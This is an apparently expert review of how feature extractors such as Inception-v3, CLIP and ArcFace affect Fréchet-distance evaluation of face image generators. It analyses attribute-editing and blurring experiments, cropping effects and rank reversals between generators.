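Generated faces often have small flaws, such as a ragged iris or an odd patch of skin. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* that classifiers and self-supervised networks learn to ignore such low-level irregularities when the content of the picture stays the same. This should be even more true of face recognisers, because their loss penalises any difference between the embeddings of a clean and a poor photograph of the same person. *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks* (2020) offers a little support. It compares two networks of the same design and reports that the first-layer filters of the face-trained one appear to respond to coarser patterns and a narrower range of colours than those of the ImageNet-trained one, although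 this is a visual impression of one older network.

However, the ArcFace loss constrains only the direction of an embedding, not its length. *Face Attribute Invertion* (2020) reports that a recognition network produces shorter embeddings for blurred, distorted or covered faces, and uses the ratio of lengths before and after an edit to measure quality. An FD on raw embeddings may therefore detect damage that does not show in their direction, and scaling every embedding to length 1 removes this information. Scaling did no harm in Sarıtaş and Ekenel's comparison of two generators, where Projected FastGAN's ArcFace distance was 3.4 times StyleGAN2's before scaling and 5.3 times after.

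Face-recognition embeddings are also not fully invariant in practice. When Kabra and Balakrishnan blurred one part of the face at a time, their recognition-based distance changed, and it changed most when they blurred the nose.

### Faces that the detector rejects

Before ArcFace can embed a picture, software usually has to find the face, locate five facial points and use them to cut out an aligned crop of 112 × 112 pixels. The detector may find no face in a generator's worst failures. If it rejects 2,000 badly distorted pictures out of 50,000, the FD describes only the other 48,000, and the generator could score better than one whose failures are just good enough for the detector to accept.

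Evaluators can mostly solve this problem by reporting the share of images with a detectable face, as *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does alongside its ArcFace similarities. For FFHQ generators, it is simpler to skip detection and crop the same region from every image, which works because FFHQ's photographs are already aligned. A badly misplaced face then counts against the generator, as it should.

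Cropping and alignment also affect the score. Alignment corrects errors in position, size and tilt before the network processes the picture, and a tight crop removes much of the hair and background. Real and generated images need to be cropped and aligned in the same way. *ID-Booth* (2025) describes diffusion models whose pictures show more than the face, and applies FFHQ's own preprocessing to those pictures before comparing them with 10,000 FFHQ photographs.

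### Fitting a Gaussian to points on a sphere

If every embedding has length 1, then ‖μ‖² + Tr(Σ) = 1 for each set of images, and the Fréchet distance simplifies to

$$FD = 2 - 2\,\mu_r\cdot\mu_g - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\left((\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Face-recognition embeddings lie on a sphere, but a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance also has points inside and outside it. In 512 dimensions, points drawn from a round Gaussian centred on the origin still lie close to a sphere, because their lengths vary by only about 3%, though the lengths vary more if the Gaussian is stretched.

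Clustering is probably the bigger problem. Liu and colleagues argue that classifier training pulls features into one group per class, which a single Gaussian describes badly. Using features of handwritten digits, they swapped the values along the two main directions of variation, after adjusting for scale. This changed the features completely but left their mean and covariance the same, so the FD stayed at zero. In face recognition each person is a class, so a set like AgeDB-30, with 16,488 photographs of 568 people, could form strong clusters under ArcFace. A set with one photograph per person could not cluster by identity.

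There is also some evidence that simple statistics describe ArcFace embeddings fairly well. *Arc2Face* (2024) describes sampling new identities from a principal-component model of the embeddings of a large photograph collection, then using them to generate faces good enough to train recognition networks. However, Ristori and colleagues note that critics of FID consider the Gaussian assumption generally invalid for neural features. This criticism is a reason to report a kernel distance as well, but hardly a reason to prefer Inception-v3, since its features are also neural.

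### Groups and styles that the network handles badly

Recognition networks may work less well for some groups of people than for others, and *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) examines demographic bias in a network trained with the ArcFace loss. If a network places different people from one group close together, FD will increase only slightly when a generator makes everyone in that group look alike. Evaluators can check for this by measuring how far apart the network places real photographs of different people in each group. Networks probably distinguish infants less well, since few infants appear in collections of celebrity photographs.

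Face-recognition embeddings are harder to defend for sketches and other non-photographic faces. *DVG-Face* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that recognisers trained on ordinary photographs often perform much worse on near-infrared images, and it treats matching sketches to photographs as a related problem. A Fréchet distance based on such a recogniser would be a poor choice for evaluating generated drawings.

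### Generators trained with an identity loss

Many face generators are trained with an identity loss, which penalises the generator when a recognition network's embedding of its output differs from that of the intended person. If the evaluator then computes FD with the same network, a low score may show only that training reduced this loss.

Fu and colleagues' generator, DVG-Face, makes matched pairs of images of invented people, in this test a thermal image and an ordinary photograph. They used the same recogniser, LightCNN, for the generator's identity loss and for the features in their "FID", which was 0.57 for DVG-Face, 0.65 for their earlier version and 0.77 for CoGAN, which has no explicit identity loss. The two images in a generated pair had an average LightCNN similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for real pairs. Fu and colleagues take this to show that the generated pairs keep a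 consistent identity, but it could also mean that the generator had overfitted to LightCNN.

Their ranking does have other support. They trained recognisers with each generator's output and tested them on real images. At a false-accept rate of 1%, the recognisers accepted 68.5% of genuine pairs when trained with DVG-Face's output, 39.3% with the earlier version's and 22.1% with CoGAN's. These recognisers also started from LightCNN, so the test is not completely independent.

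The risk is greater for systems such as Arc2Face and *HyperFace* (2024), which generate faces directly from ArcFace embeddings. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) warns of the same overlap for InstantID, a generator whose standard version uses a recognition model from the InsightFace project. The usual remedy is to score identity with a second recogniser. *FaceFeat-GAN* (2018) describes using an independent one, and *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) reports CosFace similarity beside ArcFace similarity. However, CosFace is not very independent of ArcFace. Its loss subtracts a margin from the cosine, while ArcFace's adds one to the angle, and Deng and colleagues write both as special cases of a single formula. A recogniser with a different kind of loss and different training photographs would be a better check. The risk does not apply to generators trained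 without a recogniser.

### Earlier uses of face-embedding distances

Papers that compute a Fréchet distance on face embeddings often still call it FID, as Fu and colleagues do, so the name in a results table doesn't show which extractor was used. *Multi-Attributed and Structured Text-to-Face Synthesis* (Wadhawan, Drall and colleagues, 2021) reports an "FSD" that could be mistaken for a Fréchet score. It stands for Facial Semantic Distance, and it averages the difference between the FaceNet embedding of each generated face and that of its own target photograph.

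The largest recent use is by Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), who asked in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* whether synthetic face collections could replace real ones for testing recognition software. They ranked 24 recognition models on each of 12 synthetic collections and compared the rankings with those from seven real benchmarks. They also used a small face-recognition network, IResNet18, to measure the Fréchet distance from each synthetic collection to five of the real ones. The table shows six of the collections.

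| Synthetic collection | FD to the five real collections | Average rank correlation with real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | 26.1–57.9 | 0.65 |
| MorphFace | 31.6–64.2 | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 36.6–67.6 | 0.77 |
| Vec2Face | 51.9–92.0 | 0.87 |
| HyperFace | 57.2–98.5 | 0.73 |
| ControlFace10k | 230.0–351.5 | −0.52 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low distance is necessary for a good benchmark but not sufficient. The distance identifies the one very poor collection, ControlFace10k, but ranks CemiFace ahead of the two best. One reason may be that a benchmark depends on which pictures are supposed to show the same person, and FD doesn't use that information. HyperFace's middling distances also show that generating faces from one recogniser's embeddings doesn't guarantee a low distance when another recogniser is the feature extractor.

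Real photographs can also score badly. Six of the synthetic collections were closer to Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark of real photographs, than the real collection AgeDB-30 was. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute AgeDB-30's distance from the other real collections to its wide range of ages. If they are right, a recogniser's embeddings still carry a good deal of information about age, even though training rewards matching photos of the same person at different ages.

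Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend using several feature spaces, including ones tuned to the subject. But after their test with real celebrities, Sarıtaş and Ekenel suggest that the networks or the metrics may be unsuitable for measuring realism at all.

### The comparison with medical imaging

Other fields have moved to specialised extractors. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* mentions versions of the Fréchet distance for video and for protein structures, each with its own network. Medical imaging is the closest parallel to faces, because ImageNet has no classes for faces or tumours.

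*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (Marshall, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned generators of liver and brain scans to lower the FD under different extractors, then trained tumour-segmentation networks with the synthetic scans and tested them on real patients. On one liver dataset, the overlap between predicted and true tumours was 44.5% with Inception-v3 as the extractor and 52.3% with MedDINOv3, a DINO-type network trained on abdominal CT scans. BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical pictures and their captions, also beat Inception-v3 on all three datasets.

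RadInceptionV3, which has the same design as Inception-v3 but was trained on 1.35 million labelled medical scans, did worse than the ImageNet version on two of the three. Whether medical training helped therefore depended on the training task. These experiments used FD as a training loss, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluation, but they don't particularly favour a face recogniser such as ArcFace, which was also trained with labels. The nearest face equivalent of MedDINOv3 is Kabra and Balakrishnan's face-trained SwAV, which was trained without labels.

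## Experiments that change one facial feature at a time

ArcFace's training gives reason to expect its embeddings to respond to facial structure and largely ignore hair. Kabra and Balakrishnan tested expectations of this kind on six extractors. They changed one feature at a time in many faces, kept everything else as constant as they could, and measured how much the Fréchet distance changed.

Collections of real photographs are poorly suited to such a test because facial features are correlated. People with grey hair tend to have wrinkles, so a set with more grey hair will usually differ in skin texture as well. The researchers therefore generated pairs of faces that differ in only one attribute. In a second experiment, they used real photographs and blurred one region of each.

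### Making the pairs

The first experiment starts from 1,427 base faces that a StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ produced. They all have light skin and short hair, and none has facial hair, make-up, a frown, a hat or glasses. StyleGAN2 builds each picture from a list of numbers called a latent vector. The researchers moved these vectors in directions that lighten skin and shorten hair, and human raters then removed the faces that didn't fit this description.

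The directions came from an earlier project, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues had people rate 5,000 generated faces, then fitted linear models to predict the ratings from the latent vectors. Shortening hair with their first hair-length direction also made faces look more masculine. They reduced this effect by adjusting each direction so that moving along it didn't change the predictions for the other attributes.

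Kabra and Balakrishnan then edited every base face once for each of 12 attributes. Eight of these appear in the main paper: hats, eyeglasses, skin tone, hair length, wrinkled skin, smooth skin, chubbiness and frowning. For skin tone, they used one of the directions just described. For hats, they masked out everything above the bottom of the forehead and filled the gap with Stable Diffusion, using the prompt "A photo of a face with a hat".

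The other ten edits used a text-driven tool from *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which combines StyleGAN and CLIP. To add glasses, the tool computes the direction from CLIP's text embedding of "face" to its embedding of "face with eyeglasses". It also measures how far each of StyleGAN's internal style channels moves CLIP's image embedding in that direction, by adjusting the channel up and down in 100 pairs of images. The tool leaves channels unchanged if their effect is below a threshold, β, and changes the rest together by an amount that depends on a strength setting, α. The glasses edit used α = 10 and β = 0.13.

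### From pairs to a curve

For each attribute, the researchers drew 1,000 of the 1,427 pairs, each made up of a base face and an edited one. They divided the 2,000 faces into two sets of 1,000, with a chosen difference in how common the attribute was. For hats, a difference of 60 percentage points means that 200 faces in one set and 800 in the other have hats. At 0 points each set has 500 faces with hats, and at 100 points all 1,000 are in one set. They computed the FD between the two sets, repeated the draw ten times at each difference, and plotted the average as a curve.

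The ten draws come from the same small pool, and any two share about 700 pairs, so the error bars are smaller than they would be for ten new batches of faces.

The curves are easier to interpret with a little algebra. Let Δ be the difference in proportions, from 0 to 1, and let d be the average change that an edit makes to an embedding. The two means then differ by Δd, apart from sampling error, and the mean term of the FD is

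$$\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2=\Delta^2\,\|d\|^2$$

If the share of generated people wearing hats is 10 percentage points too low, the mean term is only 1% of its value at the far end of the curve. Real generators are probably near the left-hand end for most attributes, where the differences between attributes are much smaller in absolute terms.

### Which attributes move the distance

With Inception-v3 and SwAV, the two extractors trained on ImageNet, the FD responds most to hats and hardly at all to wrinkled or smooth skin, chubbiness or frowning. The result for Inception-v3 fits the heatmaps of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, which highlighted hats and ties. SwAV was trained without ImageNet's labels, so the labels can't fully explain this pattern. Kabra and Balakrishnan point out that self-supervised training like SwAV's prepares a network well for ImageNet classification, which suggests that the network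 learns much the same features from the images alone.

The three extractors trained on faces all respond strongly to skin tone, skin texture and accessories, but FairFace is far more sensitive to hair length than the other two, an identity network (ArcFace) and a copy of SwAV trained on FFHQ. The researchers suggest this is because FairFace has to predict perceived gender, which correlates with hair length, while an identity network has to recognise the same person after a haircut. The hair-length edit had the highest strength setting of all the StyleCLIP edits (α = 15), so the other two networks' weak response is unlikely to be due to a small edit.

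CLIP embeddings respond to every attribute tested.

FD values from different extractors are not comparable, so the evidence is the pattern within each network, such as whether its curve for hats rises above its curve for wrinkles. These patterns can then be compared between networks.

### Blurring one region

The second experiment tests the effect of damage rather than proportions. Kabra and Balakrishnan used a face-segmentation network to outline nine regions in real FFHQ photographs, then replaced one region at a time with the same region from a heavily blurred copy. They computed the FD between the original and damaged photographs. For each region, they left out photographs that didn't contain it, such as those of people without hats when testing the hat region.

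The blur is strong enough to erase the detail of an eye. On a 512 × 512 image, it averages each pixel with its neighbours in a square 111 pixels wide, more than a fifth of the image's width. The standard deviation is 100 pixels, so pixels at the middle of the square's sides still get 86% of the central pixel's weight.

Dividing by the distance for completely blurred photographs puts the extractors on one scale, but comparisons between networks then depend on that divisor. Suppose blurred eyes give an FD of 2 in two networks, and full blur gives 20 in one and 200 in the other. The normalised scores are 0.1 and 0.01, only because the networks' FDs for full blur differ. Comparing regions within one network avoids the problem, since the divisor is the same for all of them.

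Blurring the eyes barely changes the distance with Inception-v3 or SwAV, and SwAV is also insensitive to blurring of the nose and mouth. FairFace and the face-trained SwAV are insensitive to damage to the eyes, nose, mouth and lips. The identity network is sensitive to all of these but only slightly sensitive to blurred hair. With CLIP, blurring any region produces a substantial distance, even if the region covers few pixels.

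| Extractor | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Hats | Skin texture, chubbiness, frowning; blurred eyes |
| SwAV (ImageNet) | Hats | Skin texture, chubbiness, frowning; blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
| SwAV (FFHQ) | Skin tone, skin texture, accessories | Hair length; blurred hair, eyes, nose and mouth |
| FairFace | Skin tone, skin texture, accessories, hair length | Blurred eyes, nose and mouth |
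| ArcFace (identity) | Skin tone, skin texture, accessories; blurred eyes, nose and mouth | Hair length; blurred hair |
| CLIP | Every attribute and every blurred region | None of those tested |

The two SwAV rows are the most informative comparison in the table, because the networks share a design and a training task. Training on faces instead of ImageNet shifted the emphasis from hats to skin, but it did not make the network notice a face with smeared eyes. The task may be the reason. SwAV has to match different crops of one picture, and many crops of a portrait contain no eyes, so features that describe the eyes are not much use for matching. (The pair is not perfectly matched: the ImageNet version trained for 800 passes over its data and the face version for 400.)

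Kabra and Balakrishnan slightly overstate their results when they conclude that consistent damage to the eyes, nose or mouth will not affect the FD in ImageNet-based feature spaces. They report insensitivity to all three only for SwAV, and for Inception-v3 they report it only for the eyes.

The identity network's result doesn't settle whether face recognisers ignore small flaws, because a blur this heavy removes the structure that identifies someone.

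### When the mean and covariance terms offset each other

In the supplement, Kabra and Balakrishnan plot FD's two terms separately for each attribute. As the sets become more lopsided, the mean term grows while the covariance term shrinks, so the two changes offset each other. The researchers attribute the smaller covariance term to each set becoming more uniform.

Suppose, for example, that base faces have a variance of 1 in a single feature, and adding a hat shifts that feature by 2. A set in which a share p of the faces wear hats then has a variance of 1 + 4p(1 − p) in that feature.

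| Difference in hats | Share with hats in each set | Variance in each set | Mean term | True covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% and 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 25% and 75% | 1.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% and 100% | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Both sets become more uniform at the same rate, so the true covariance term stays at zero. Real edits change some faces more than others, which could make the true term rise towards the right-hand end. It can't fall below its starting point, because at a difference of 0% the two sets are random samples from the same mixture. The true distance between them is therefore zero, and since neither term can be negative, both must be zero.

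A covariance term that starts high and then shrinks must therefore come at least partly from having only 1,000 faces per set. Two small samples from one population have slightly different covariances by chance, and FD counts that difference as distance. This excess is larger when the faces are more varied. The offset in this experiment may reflect sample size more than hats or wrinkles.

The two terms can still actually offset each other. Lee and Kim broke down the rise in FID that came with extra sampling steps and found that the 440 or so most important directions accounted for 1.62 times the final increase. The remaining directions cancelled the excess because the extra steps had reduced the variance of the generated images in those directions by about 1.5%. A plot of total FID alone would have shown only a modest rise.

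### What sets of 1,000 do to the curves

Kabra and Balakrishnan acknowledge that sets of 1,000 give biased estimates, but argue that the trends and shapes of the curves are accurate because the sample size was the same throughout. Equal sample sizes don't guarantee this, because the bias also depends on the images being scored, as Chong and Forsyth (2019) show in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. They trained one GAN design twice, and which copy had the better FID depended on how many images they scored. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) likewise warns that there is no particular reason to expect equal bias for different pairs of distributions, even at equal sample sizes.

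If small samples add 5 to every FD, an attribute with a true effect of 1 raises the measured FD from 5 to 6, and one with a true effect of 50 raises it from 5 to 55. On the researchers' logarithmic axis, the first curve looks flat. This could explain some of the apparent insensitivity to wrinkles and frowns, particularly for Inception-v3 and SwAV, because the distribution of their 2,048-number embeddings is harder to estimate from 1,000 faces than that of 512-number embeddings.

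Much of the sampling error would cancel if the two faces in a pair always went into opposite sets, because both sets would then show the same 1,000 people. The order of attributes with very different curves, such as hats and frowning under Inception-v3, is probably reliable, but small gaps between curves are not worth interpreting.

The blurring experiment is largely free of this problem. It compares photographs with altered copies of themselves, so without any blur the FD would be exactly zero at any sample size.

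### How well the edits isolate one feature

These experiments rely on edits that change only one feature. *CounterFace* (2024), which describes a set of edited faces for testing recognition software, adopts three requirements. The edited face must look natural and keep the person's identity, it must show the intended attribute, and no other listed attribute may change. Kabra and Balakrishnan chose the editing method for each attribute based on how well it met these requirements, and they concede that some unintended changes remain.

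The hat edit is the clearest problem because it replaces everything above the forehead, including hair and background, with the output of a different generator. An extractor could respond to the missing hair, the new background or Stable Diffusion's texture as well as to the hat. This matters less for Inception-v3, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' heatmaps, which did not involve any editing, also highlighted hats.

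StyleCLIP edits can spread to other attributes when the threshold β is low. In an example from Patashnik and colleagues, an edit with a high threshold only turned the hair grey, while one with a lower threshold also changed wrinkles and face shape. The edits for wrinkled and smooth skin used β = 0.09, the lowest of the ten values, so they are the most suspect, although thresholds for different prompts are not strictly comparable. StyleCLIP's global directions, the version with the α and β settings, also have no component that preserves identity, so a strong response from ArcFace to wrinkled skin could mean that the edit made some people look like somebody else.

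Balakrishnan and colleagues handled this problem more thoroughly in the earlier project. For every edited face, they collected five ratings on each of eight scales, such as age, make-up and how fake the picture looked. They discarded the unrealistic faces and adjusted statistically for the unintended changes, but still suspected that they had missed changes in earrings. In the FD study, the raters checked only the base faces. A similar adjustment would be awkward for FD, which has one value per pair of sets rather than one per face, but rejecting bad edits would have been straightforward.

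The edits also differ in size. A hat fills the top of the picture, while a frown changes a few small areas. Inception-v3 responds more to hats than to frowns in these particular edits, but some of that gap reflects how much of the image changed. The comparison with CLIP is stronger evidence because the same frowns produced a clear response there.

Finally, all the base faces come from one generator and have light skin and short hair. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the extractors responds as strongly to wrinkles on other kinds of faces, such as those with dark skin.

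### CLIP's built-in advantage

CLIP's success on every attribute is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems, because most of the edits were selected using CLIP. StyleCLIP, which was used for ten of the 12 attributes and six of the eight in the main paper, selects style channels by how far they move CLIP's image embedding. An edit that barely changed the embedding would therefore have been excluded. Selection and evaluation probably used the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. StyleCLIP's official notebook, as reproduced by Analytics India Magazine, loads that version, and Kabra and Balakrishnan used it as their CLIP extractor.

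None of the other five extractors had this advantage. A fairer test would select the edits using human ratings, as was done for the skin-tone edit, or using a network that is not one of the extractors.

The blurring experiment avoids this circularity because a segmentation network chose the regions, the blur followed a fixed formula, and the photographs were real. CLIP embeddings still responded to every region, including the small ones. This is the best evidence for CLIP in the study, and it does not depend on the attribute results.

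### Why the researchers recommend CLIP over the identity network

Kabra and Balakrishnan advise developers to use large image-language models like CLIP instead of extractors trained on ImageNet. They say CLIP's broad sensitivity likely comes from its massive training dataset and from captions, which describe many visible details that a fixed list of classes leaves out. Unlike an identity label, a caption may mention a frown, a fringe or glasses.

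They base their case against relying on the identity network on the hair result. A generator could produce smeared or implausible hair on every face, and its ArcFace distance would barely rise. They warn more generally against assuming that a network trained on faces will be sensitive to everything about faces. FairFace, for example, responds weakly to blurred eyes. Their 2023 preprint had already advised using several feature spaces, partly because the identity network ranked generators differently from the others.

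The recommendation assumes that a score should respond to every change, which isn't obviously right. Someone generating faces to test recognition software may prefer a distance that ignores hats and haircuts. An extractor that responds to every change could also weight the changes wrongly. Most people would mind a face with blurred eyes far more than a set with too few hats, but an extractor could register both and give the missing hats more weight. Kabra and Balakrishnan did not ask anyone to judge the edited or blurred sets, so their results can rule out an extractor that misses visible damage, but they can't show that CLIP's weighting matches a viewer's.

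## How rankings of face generators change with the extractor

An extractor can be insensitive to blurred eyes and still rank generators correctly if the generators that produce bad eyes also do worse on the features it detects. Anyone choosing an extractor therefore needs to know whether the choice changes the ranking of actual generators. Kabra and Balakrishnan scored four public face generators with each of their six extractors, using 50,000 images per generator and all 70,000 FFHQ photographs. The results are in their full preprint but not in the shorter workshop paper.

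Two of the four generators, StyleGAN2 and EG3D, are GANs. EG3D builds a three-dimensional head and renders it from a chosen camera position. The third is a latent diffusion model (LDM), which starts from random noise in a compressed version of the image and removes it step by step. The fourth, NVAE, is a variational autoencoder. It learns to compress photographs into codes and rebuild them, and then makes new faces from random codes. The researchers scored both GANs with and without truncation, which gives six entries.

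### A reversal between StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model

| Generator | FD, Inception-v3 | Rank | FD, identity network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 3.1 | 1 | 17.8 | 2 |
| LDM | 10.0 | 2 | 6.9 | 1 |
| EG3D | 16.5 | 3 | 162.0 | 5 |
| StyleGAN2, truncated | 21.0 | 4 | 61.2 | 4 |
| NVAE | 35.9 | 5 | 44.1 | 3 |
| EG3D, truncated | 40.2 | 6 | 221.3 | 6 |

On Inception-v3 embeddings, StyleGAN2's distance is less than a third of LDM's. On the identity network's embeddings, it is 2.6 times LDM's.

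Six entries make 15 pairs, and four of them change order between the two columns: StyleGAN2 and LDM, EG3D and truncated StyleGAN2, EG3D and NVAE, and truncated StyleGAN2 and NVAE. Kendall's rank correlation subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number that keep their order, and divides by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{11-4}{15} \approx 0.47$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite orders. Two random orderings of six items would agree at least as well as these two about 14% of the time, so the table is weak evidence that the two extractors agree at all.

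The other four extractors rank the generators much more like Inception-v3 than the identity network does. CLIP puts all six entries in the same order as Inception-v3. SwAV, FairFace and the face-trained SwAV each reverse two of the 15 pairs, for a correlation of 0.73, and all of them place StyleGAN2 first and LDM second. Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend replacing Inception-v3 with CLIP, but doing so would not have changed the ranking in their own table.

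Precision and recall explain the reversal. On Inception-v3 embeddings, LDM has higher precision (72.2% against 67.4%) and StyleGAN2 has higher recall (50.2% against 38.5%). On identity embeddings, StyleGAN2 has higher precision (59.4% against 37.8%) and LDM has higher recall (22.8% against 3.5%). On these identity embeddings, an LDM face is less likely than a StyleGAN2 face to be close to a real one, but LDM's faces as a group match the real population better.

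Kabra and Balakrishnan suggest that LDM covers more identities because it avoids mode collapse, the tendency of GANs to produce only part of the range they trained on. NVAE fits this explanation, since it isn't a GAN either and it rises from fifth place to third. But image resolution would also explain this pattern. The public FFHQ versions of LDM and NVAE produce 256-pixel faces, while this StyleGAN2 produces 1024-pixel ones. Inception-v3 takes a 299-pixel input, so it can register some of the detail that the 256-pixel faces lack, while a recogniser that shrinks every face to 112 pixels mostly can't. Shrinking the photographs and all the generated faces to 256 pixels before scoring would help to separate the two explanations.

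LDM's recall may also overstate its variety. Recall is the share of real faces whose embeddings fall inside balls drawn around the generated embeddings. These balls are larger when the generated embeddings are scattered, so they cover more real faces. LDM's low precision suggests that its embeddings are scattered.

Sarıtaş and Ekenel measured StyleGAN2's recall on ArcFace embeddings as 68.3%, while Kabra and Balakrishnan measured it as 3.5%. Multiplying every embedding by the same number doesn't change recall, so the gap must come from differences in the recognisers, the cropping, the size of the neighbourhoods or the generated samples. This is another reason to be cautious about LDM's first place on identity, which is based on one recogniser and one pipeline because Sarıtaş and Ekenel did not test a diffusion model.

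### Whether EG3D's crop explains its identity distance

EG3D drops from third place to fifth on the identity network, where its distance is nine times StyleGAN2's. A difference in cropping could be the cause. NVIDIA states in its description of EG3D that it realigned and recropped FFHQ for this generator. *GGHead* (2024), which presents a later 3D head generator and starts from the same version of FFHQ, describes that version as aligned by facial landmarks and cropped to 512 pixels. Kabra and Balakrishnan used the entire FFHQ dataset as their reference set and mention no correction for the crop. If they used the standard crop, every EG3D face differed from the reference photographs in size and position, regardless of its quality.

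The Inception-v3 column supports this suspicion. *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced EG3D, reports an FID of 4.7 on FFHQ at 512 pixels, while Kabra and Balakrishnan report 16.5. Their pipeline does not seem to inflate every score, since their 3.1 for StyleGAN2 is below the 4.7 that Sarıtaş and Ekenel measured. The crop could explain EG3D's higher score, but so could the camera positions. EG3D needs one for each face, and positions unlike those in the training photographs will also raise the distance.

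The evidence for the identity distance is mixed. EG3D's distance is about 23 times StyleGAN2's with the face-trained SwAV, 21 times with FairFace, 9 times with the identity network, 5 times with Inception-v3, and 4 times with CLIP and the ImageNet SwAV. The ratio is highest for the three extractors trained only on faces, as it might be if that training had made them sensitive to changes in the face's position.

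On identity embeddings, EG3D has higher precision than StyleGAN2 (86.0% of its faces fall near real ones, compared with 59.4%), but its recall is 0.0%. Its faces therefore seem to occupy a small region inside the real population. If the crop had pushed their embeddings away from those of real faces, precision should have fallen. The crop might instead bunch the embeddings together, or EG3D might produce a narrow range of people. Kabra and Balakrishnan attribute the high precision to EG3D's modeling of 3D geometry, which may help it with noses and eyes, but that would not explain the 0.0% recall.

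One could test the crop's effect directly by applying EG3D's crop to real FFHQ photographs and measuring their Fréchet distance from the same photographs in the standard crop. The people would be identical, so any distance would come from the crop. Without that test, the crop plausibly explains part of EG3D's Inception-v3 distance, but it is unclear whether it also contributes to the identity distance.

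The EG3D results don't explain the wider disagreement between the two extractors. With both EG3D rows removed, the extractors still rank two of the remaining six pairs in the opposite order, and the rank correlation falls to 0.33.

### A GAN that learned from ImageNet features

Inception-v3 and CLIP agree on every pair in Kabra and Balakrishnan's table, but they disagree about Projected FastGAN. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator learns from scratch to tell real pictures from generated ones. Projected FastGAN's discriminator works on features from EfficientNet, a network already trained on ImageNet. The generator learns to make those features resemble those of real photographs, so its training directly rewards ImageNet content. Using pretrained features speeds up training and greatly lowers FID, but people preferred StyleGAN2's faces in a study by the method's own developers.

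Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the two generators at roughly equal FID and similar recall. They inspected random samples and found many more distortions in Projected FastGAN's faces. Its CLIP distance was also much worse. Matching the generators on FID and recall makes it hard to argue that Projected FastGAN's FID was fair because it had merely traded quality for variety.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that information leaks from the pretrained network, so the generator reproduces ImageNet-like aspects of the photographs more closely than faces. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this leak, because FastGAN and StyleGAN2 also differ in architecture. Training FastGAN with and without the pretrained features would isolate it. The researchers suspect a similar effect when an ImageNet classifier helps select the training images or guides the sampling.

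They also revisit an older finding that changing the network changes FID values but hardly changes the ranking of the models. They think this probably holds only when both networks are ImageNet classifiers. That claim may be a little too broad for faces, because CLIP preserved Inception-v3's ranking in Kabra and Balakrishnan's table, where neither GAN has an ImageNet-trained discriminator.

Sarıtaş and Ekenel evaluated the same two generators with four extractors and four measures. They generated 50,000 faces with each generator at 256 × 256 pixels. Each cell in the table gives StyleGAN2's score first and Projected FastGAN's second.

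| Extractor | FD | Kernel distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 4.721 / 4.520 | 0.0018 / 0.0009 | 68.4% / 65.9% | 41.3% / 47.9% |
| CLIP | 2.173 / 4.111 | 0.0053 / 0.0087 | 73.6% / 60.5% | 36.1% / 34.9% |
| DINOv2 | 53.3 / 64.3 | 0.1012 / 0.1298 | 53.8% / 48.1% | 17.2% / 18.0% |
| ArcFace | 0.825 / 2.820 | 0.0029 / 0.0095 | 75.4% / 72.5% | 68.3% / 64.8% |

Projected FastGAN has a lower FD than StyleGAN2 only with Inception-v3, and only by about 4%. Its kernel distance on the same embeddings is half StyleGAN2's, so the Gaussian assumption doesn't explain the order. StyleGAN2 has higher precision even with Inception-v3. Projected FastGAN's lower FD seems to come from its coverage, which is also slightly higher than StyleGAN2's with DINOv2.

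The table is a limited test of extractors. Sarıtaş and Ekenel assume, based on work by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, that StyleGAN2 is better than Projected FastGAN, and they judge each extractor by whether it gives StyleGAN2 the lower distance. An extractor that ranked the two at random would pass half the time. The result counts against Inception-v3, but it can't be used to rank ArcFace, CLIP and DINOv2, which all passed. Projected FastGAN's distance is 3.4 times StyleGAN2's with ArcFace, 1.9 times with CLIP and 1.2 times with DINOv2, but the study doesn't establish how large the gap should be.

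### Why dividing by length changes the order

When Sarıtaş and Ekenel divided every embedding by its own length, the Inception-v3 result reversed and StyleGAN2 came out ahead. An embedding has a direction, which records the mix of features in a picture, and a length, which records how strongly the network responds overall. FD on raw embeddings measures differences in both, whereas dividing by length leaves only differences in direction.

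Dividing each embedding by its length can change which generator ranks first. Suppose every real photograph has the embedding (10, 0), every face from generator C has (12, 0) and every face from generator D has (10, 1). None of the sets varies, so FD is the squared distance between the means, which is 4 for C and 1 for D. After division by length, the real photographs and C's faces are both at (1, 0), while D's faces are at about (0.995, 0.0995). C now scores 0 and D about 0.01, so C ranks first. The order reverses because the division removes differences in the strength of the features, which were C's only error, but keeps differences in their mix, which were most of D's.

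Like D, Projected FastGAN loses its raw lead when the lengths of the embeddings are removed, so the lead must depend at least partly on those lengths. A generator trained on ImageNet features could learn to trigger such features about as strongly as real photographs do, which would fit the leak that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe. Sarıtaş and Ekenel don't report the lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

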